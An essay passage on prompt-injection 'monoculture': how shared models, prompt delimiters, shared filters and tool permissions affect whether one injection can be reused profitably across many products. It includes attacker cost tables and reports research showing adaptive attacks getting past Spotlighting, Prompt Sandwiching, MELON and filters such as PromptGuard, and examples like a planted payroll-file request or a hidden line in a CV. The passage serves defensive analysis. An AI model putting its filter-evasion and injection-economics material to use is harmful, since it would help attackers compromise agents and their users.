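Blaster exploited a buffer overflow, a common flaw at the time. It occurs when a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input but doesn't check the input's length, so a longer input overwrites the memory next to it. That memory may hold the address of the next instruction the program should run. An attacker who changes this address can direct the program to other code, but has to know that code's address.

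An exploit may rely on a memory address in the program it attacks, and that address is often the same in identical copies of the program. Shmatikov notes in the university lecture slides *Address Space Layout Randomization* that Slammer infected 75,000 database servers using the same code on every machine. Address randomisation places parts of the program at random locations in memory on each computer. Every copy still has the flaw, but an exploit that uses a fixed address will usually just crash the program.

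The protection depends on how many addresses are possible. *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (Shacham, Page and colleagues, 2004) describes an attack on a web server running on a 32-bit Linux system that randomised its addresses. The researchers added a buffer overflow to the server, modelled on a real one. Their exploit needed only one random number, which had 16 bits and so 65,536 possible values. A wrong guess crashed the part of the server handling that connection, and the server replaced it with a copy that had the same layout, so the attacker could rule out one value at a time. On average, the attack needed 32,768 guesses and took 216 seconds.

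Choosing a new layout after every crash only doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs, from 32,768 to 65,536, because the attacker can no longer rule out values that have failed. Adding random bits is far more effective, because each one doubles the number of possible values. With 40 bits, the same attack at the same speed would take about 115 years on average. Shacham and colleagues therefore thought that 64-bit computers, which have room for many more random bits, were the most promising solution.

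In the terms used for injections, an attacker who gets only one guess per computer has a reuse rate of 1 in 65,536. An attacker who can keep guessing has a much higher reuse rate, but the per-target cost rises because repeated guessing takes time and causes crashes that someone may notice. The discovery cost hardly changes, since the attacker finds the flaw only once.

### From Windows to language models

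Bommasani and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, called this concern homogenisation. A foundation model is a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. An improvement to the model can help every product built on it, but those products also inherit the model's defects. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) extends the concern to agents and says that those built on a few similar models are likely to share security weaknesses and ways of failing.

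The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review published that February, warns that reliance on a few models creates single points of failure, and that one vulnerability can cause harm in several sectors at once. It adds that separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities, because they seem to process information in similar ways. The report does not estimate how often an attack on one product works on another.

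The Windows comparison is only partly accurate. Products that call the same hosted model use identical weights, which makes them more alike in this respect than two Windows computers with different patches. But a model's outputs are random, so the same injection may work on one run and fail on the next.

This randomness doesn't protect a population of products the way address randomisation does, because there is no secret for the attacker to guess and every product draws its responses from the same model. An override that works half the time will still work on about half of the similar products it reaches, and a mass attacker doesn't need to know in advance which ones.

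Schneier's point about different surroundings applies even more strongly here. In tests by Kan and colleagues, the same injection worked almost every time in one coding tool and never in another, although both ran the same model.

Another difference is that a language model has no single faulty line of code to patch, so products may still share a weaker form of the same flaw after a repair. But the provider can update a hosted model for everyone at once, which removes much of the delay that Geer and colleagues complained about.

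Most injections also don't spread by themselves. The attacker, or a page the attacker has prepared, has to reach each product. If only half of all products share a weakness, the attacker succeeds about half as often as if they all did. The same change would reduce a worm's infections far more, because a computer it fails to infect can't infect others. Diversity therefore protects less against ordinary injections than one would expect from the Windows debate, unless agents begin to pass injections to one another.

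Stamp's distinction between flaws in a program and flaws in a protocol may matter even more. Different language models all have to read ordinary English and act on requests written in it. An injection that makes a harmful action look like a sensible part of the user's task is closer to an attack on that shared protocol, which diversity can't prevent. The nonsense tokens that Hofer and colleagues optimised on one small model are closer to an exploit for a particular program, and they almost never worked on models from other companies.

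### Different models

If products run on different models, an injection that depends on one of those models has a lower average reuse rate. The table below shows how much this could affect the illustrative attacker, who spends $20,000 on discovery and $2 on each of 40,000 products, and earns $50 per success. It assumes the models have equal shares of the products, and the injection works on 14% of products that use the model it was made for and on no others.

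| Number of models | Average q | Profit if the attacker can't tell which model a product uses | Profit if the attacker can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| 2 | 0.07 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| 4 | 0.035 | Loss of $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 10 | 0.014 | Loss of $72,000 | None |

The attack is still profitable with two models, which agrees with Schneier's view that two varieties are not enough. Four models make it unprofitable, provided the attacker can't pick out the right products. The break-even share at this scale is about 36%, so a 50% cap like the one proposed for Windows wouldn't stop the attack.

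The assumption that the injection never works on another model favors the defender, since many injections do transfer. An attacker can also develop a text against several models at once. Finding such a text takes more work, but the attacker does it only once, and the work per target stays almost the same. Different models increase the work per target only if the attacker has to write a separate text for each product, for example because every developer has fine-tuned its own version. Even then, an attacker who can reuse a system that writes injections may need little effort for each new text.

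A developer also has to consider how well the alternatives resist attack. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, attackers succeeded about 17 times as often per attempt on the weakest model as on the strongest. A developer who moves from a popular, robust model to a rare, weak one avoids some reused attacks but makes their product much easier to attack directly.

Using two models in one product can help or hurt. Suppose a product clicks a link only if two models agree that it should. In the web tests by Korgul and colleagues, GPT-5 fell for 80 of 630 attacks and DeepSeek-R1 for 273, with 71 in common. If the models behaved the same way when working together, the pair would fall for those 71, or 11.3%, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5 alone, a small gain for the expense of running a second model. If the two models' failures had been unrelated, the pair would have fallen for about 5.5%.

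If either model can act without the other's agreement, 282 attacks, or 44.8%, would succeed. Schneier and the Air Force workshop described the same danger in networks, where an attacker can enter through the weakest computer. A product that sends easy subtasks to a cheap model and gives that model the same tools may have this problem.

### Prompt formats and delimiters

Developers can also make their prompts differ. A product could put a random string before and after each web page and tell the model that everything between the two strings is data. This resembles address randomisation, but enough randomness is easy to supply, since a string of 16 random hexadecimal characters has 64 bits. The product can choose a new string for every request, so an attacker cannot reuse one that leaked from an earlier conversation.

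Random delimiter strings should lower q for injections that work by imitating the end of the data section. But most attackers don't have to imitate it, because an injection can instead make the model treat the text between the delimiters as relevant to the task. A buffer overflow exploit, by contrast, can't work without an address.

The best evidence on how such defences perform comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They chose or adjusted the attack to suit each defence, using automated searches and a competition with more than 500 people. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all.

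One of the defences, Spotlighting, marks parts of the input with special delimiters. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. The fixed attacks supplied with AgentDojo had success rates as low as 1%. When Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks that would get past each defence, the attack success rate rose above 95% for both. Participants in the competition also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and the kinds that worked without them.

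The tests did not include delimiters that vary between products, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But since the same kinds of attack worked with or without the defences, random delimiters would probably not have stopped most of them.

Keeping part of a product's defence secret may add some protection. MELON, another of the defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one that the attacker isn't supposed to know. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from an injection. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded in 76% of cases without knowledge of the defence, and in 95% with full knowledge of it. If each developer used a different hidden request, attackers might therefore do somewhat worse, but they would still succeed most of the time.

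The markers that separate messages are one format that developers can't easily randomise, because they have to be the ones the model learned in training. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, imitation markers worked less often when they came from another model's format. An attacker might therefore lose much of the benefit of imitating markers if each customer's copy of a model had learned private ones. But the provider would have to train a separate version for each customer, and would lose the savings from running one model for everyone.

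### What adaptation costs the attacker

These defences may still help against reuse, despite Nasr and colleagues' results. The success rate of fixed attacks is evidence about q for an attacker who sends the same text to everyone, while the success rate of adapted attacks shows what happens if the attacker does more work for each defence. It matters to a mass attacker whether they have to do that work once or for every product.

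Suppose adapted text overrides the model 95% of the time, 40% of products have the right tool, and nothing else stops the attack. Each product is then worth an average of 0.95 × 0.4 × $50 = $19 to the attacker. If adapting the text to each product cost more than $19, the mass attack would lose money, even though almost every override would work. If one adaptation worked on all 40,000 products, it could cost $100,000 and add only $2.50 per product.

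The study doesn't report how much work it would take to adapt an attack to each new product. An automated search can need many attempts, so repeating it thousands of times would be a lot of work. But an attacker who starts with text that has already worked on a similar defence might need far fewer attempts.

### Filters that many products share

A filter that blocks an injection lowers q, and a developer can add one without changing the model. But many developers buy or download the same filters, so the filters can themselves become a monoculture.

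An attacker can get a copy of a shared filter, test text against it in private, and revise the text until it passes. The developers who use the filter see none of the failed attempts. The attacker has to do this search only once, so a shared filter makes a working injection harder to find but adds no work for each additional target.

Nasr and colleagues tested four filters in roughly this way, giving their automated attacker each filter's verdict and confidence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Products don't normally reveal a filter's confidence to outsiders, but an attacker with a private copy of the filter can read it directly. PromptGuard, for example, is part of an open-source package.

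Suppose the attacker has prepared a text that passes one filter 95% of the time. As in the earlier example, the override works on half of all products, and 40% of those can carry out the action. If every product uses that filter, q is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the attacker gains an average of $7.50 per product after the $2 cost. If products are instead divided equally among five filters, and the text passes the other four 40% of the time each, the average chance of passing falls to 51% and q falls to about 0.10. The average gain falls to $3.10, so the attack is less profitable but still worth carrying out.

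Separately trained filters could also share many blind spots. Three of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested are small language models of the same type, trained on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks. The injections that got past them often looked like ordinary business instructions, which a filter can't block without also blocking legitimate text. Adding more filters to the same product didn't solve this. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, who are the most likely to reuse a well-known injection unchanged.

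A filter may be most likely to miss the same injections as the product it protects when both are built on the same model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which discusses AI systems that write, defend and test software, argues that stages built on similar models tend to fail in the same places. It cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. If an injection makes an action look reasonable to the model that runs a mail assistant, a filter using the same model may also judge the action reasonable. This suggests using a filter built on another developer's model, although the evidence cited concerns errors in general, not prompt injections specifically.

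### Limits on tools and permissions

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke works by limiting what the agent can do. Such limits lower the probability that a product can carry out the attacker's action, which puts a ceiling on q. If only 10% of products can send a file to a stranger, an injection designed to trigger that action can't have a reuse rate above 10%, even if the model follows it every time.

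In the illustrative case, cutting availability from 40% to 10% reduces q from 0.14 to 0.035, and the attack loses money. Availability still limits the attacker's earnings if the other defences fail completely. An attacker whose text always overrides the model and passes the filters would earn an average of $18 per product after costs at 40% availability, and $3 at 10%. Permissions alone would make that attack unprofitable only if fewer than 4% of products allowed the action.

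An attacker can respond by asking for something the product allows. This may mean writing different action parts for different products, which raises c, or accepting a less valuable result, which lowers v. A mail assistant that can only save drafts can't send a payroll file, but it might still put a false bank account number in a draft that the user then sends.

Developers often can't remove a tool, because the product needs it. *Defeating prompt injections by design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that instead limits how an agent uses its tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. An ordinary agent reads the notes and then decides what to do, so text planted in the notes can change its plan.

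CaMeL divides the work between two models. Suppose a user asks for a document to be sent, and the document's name and the recipient's address are in a set of notes. The first model receives the request but not the notes, and writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the address and the document's name, fetches the document, and sends it. The second model reads the notes and extracts the two items, but has no tools. If someone has added an instruction to the notes to send the payroll file as well, it may mislead the second model, but the program has no step that sends a second file.

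The attacker could still replace Bob's address in the notes with their own, so the software that runs the program tracks where each piece of information came from and who is allowed to see it. A rule might require the user's approval before the assistant sends a document to anyone who doesn't already have access to it. The attacker's address would fail this check even though the model had identified it as Bob's.

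On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the ordinary tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an agent without them. In a real product, someone would also have to write the rules and keep them up to date, and users who see too many approval requests may start to accept them without reading. Protected agents also have trouble with tasks whose next step depends on what a document says, such as a request to do whatever an email asks.

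CaMeL doesn't protect against injections that only change what the model writes. In the recruiter's tool, a hidden line in a CV could still raise the candidate's score, because the model has to read the CV and the score is the output the recruiter asked for. Products like this must always let the model produce the output that the attacker wants to change, so the developer has to rely on the model to resist the injection, on filters, or on a person who reads the CV.

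If thousands of products used the same software to enforce such rules, they would share any flaw in it, as Windows computers did in 2003. But it would be an ordinary programming flaw that someone could find and correct in the code.
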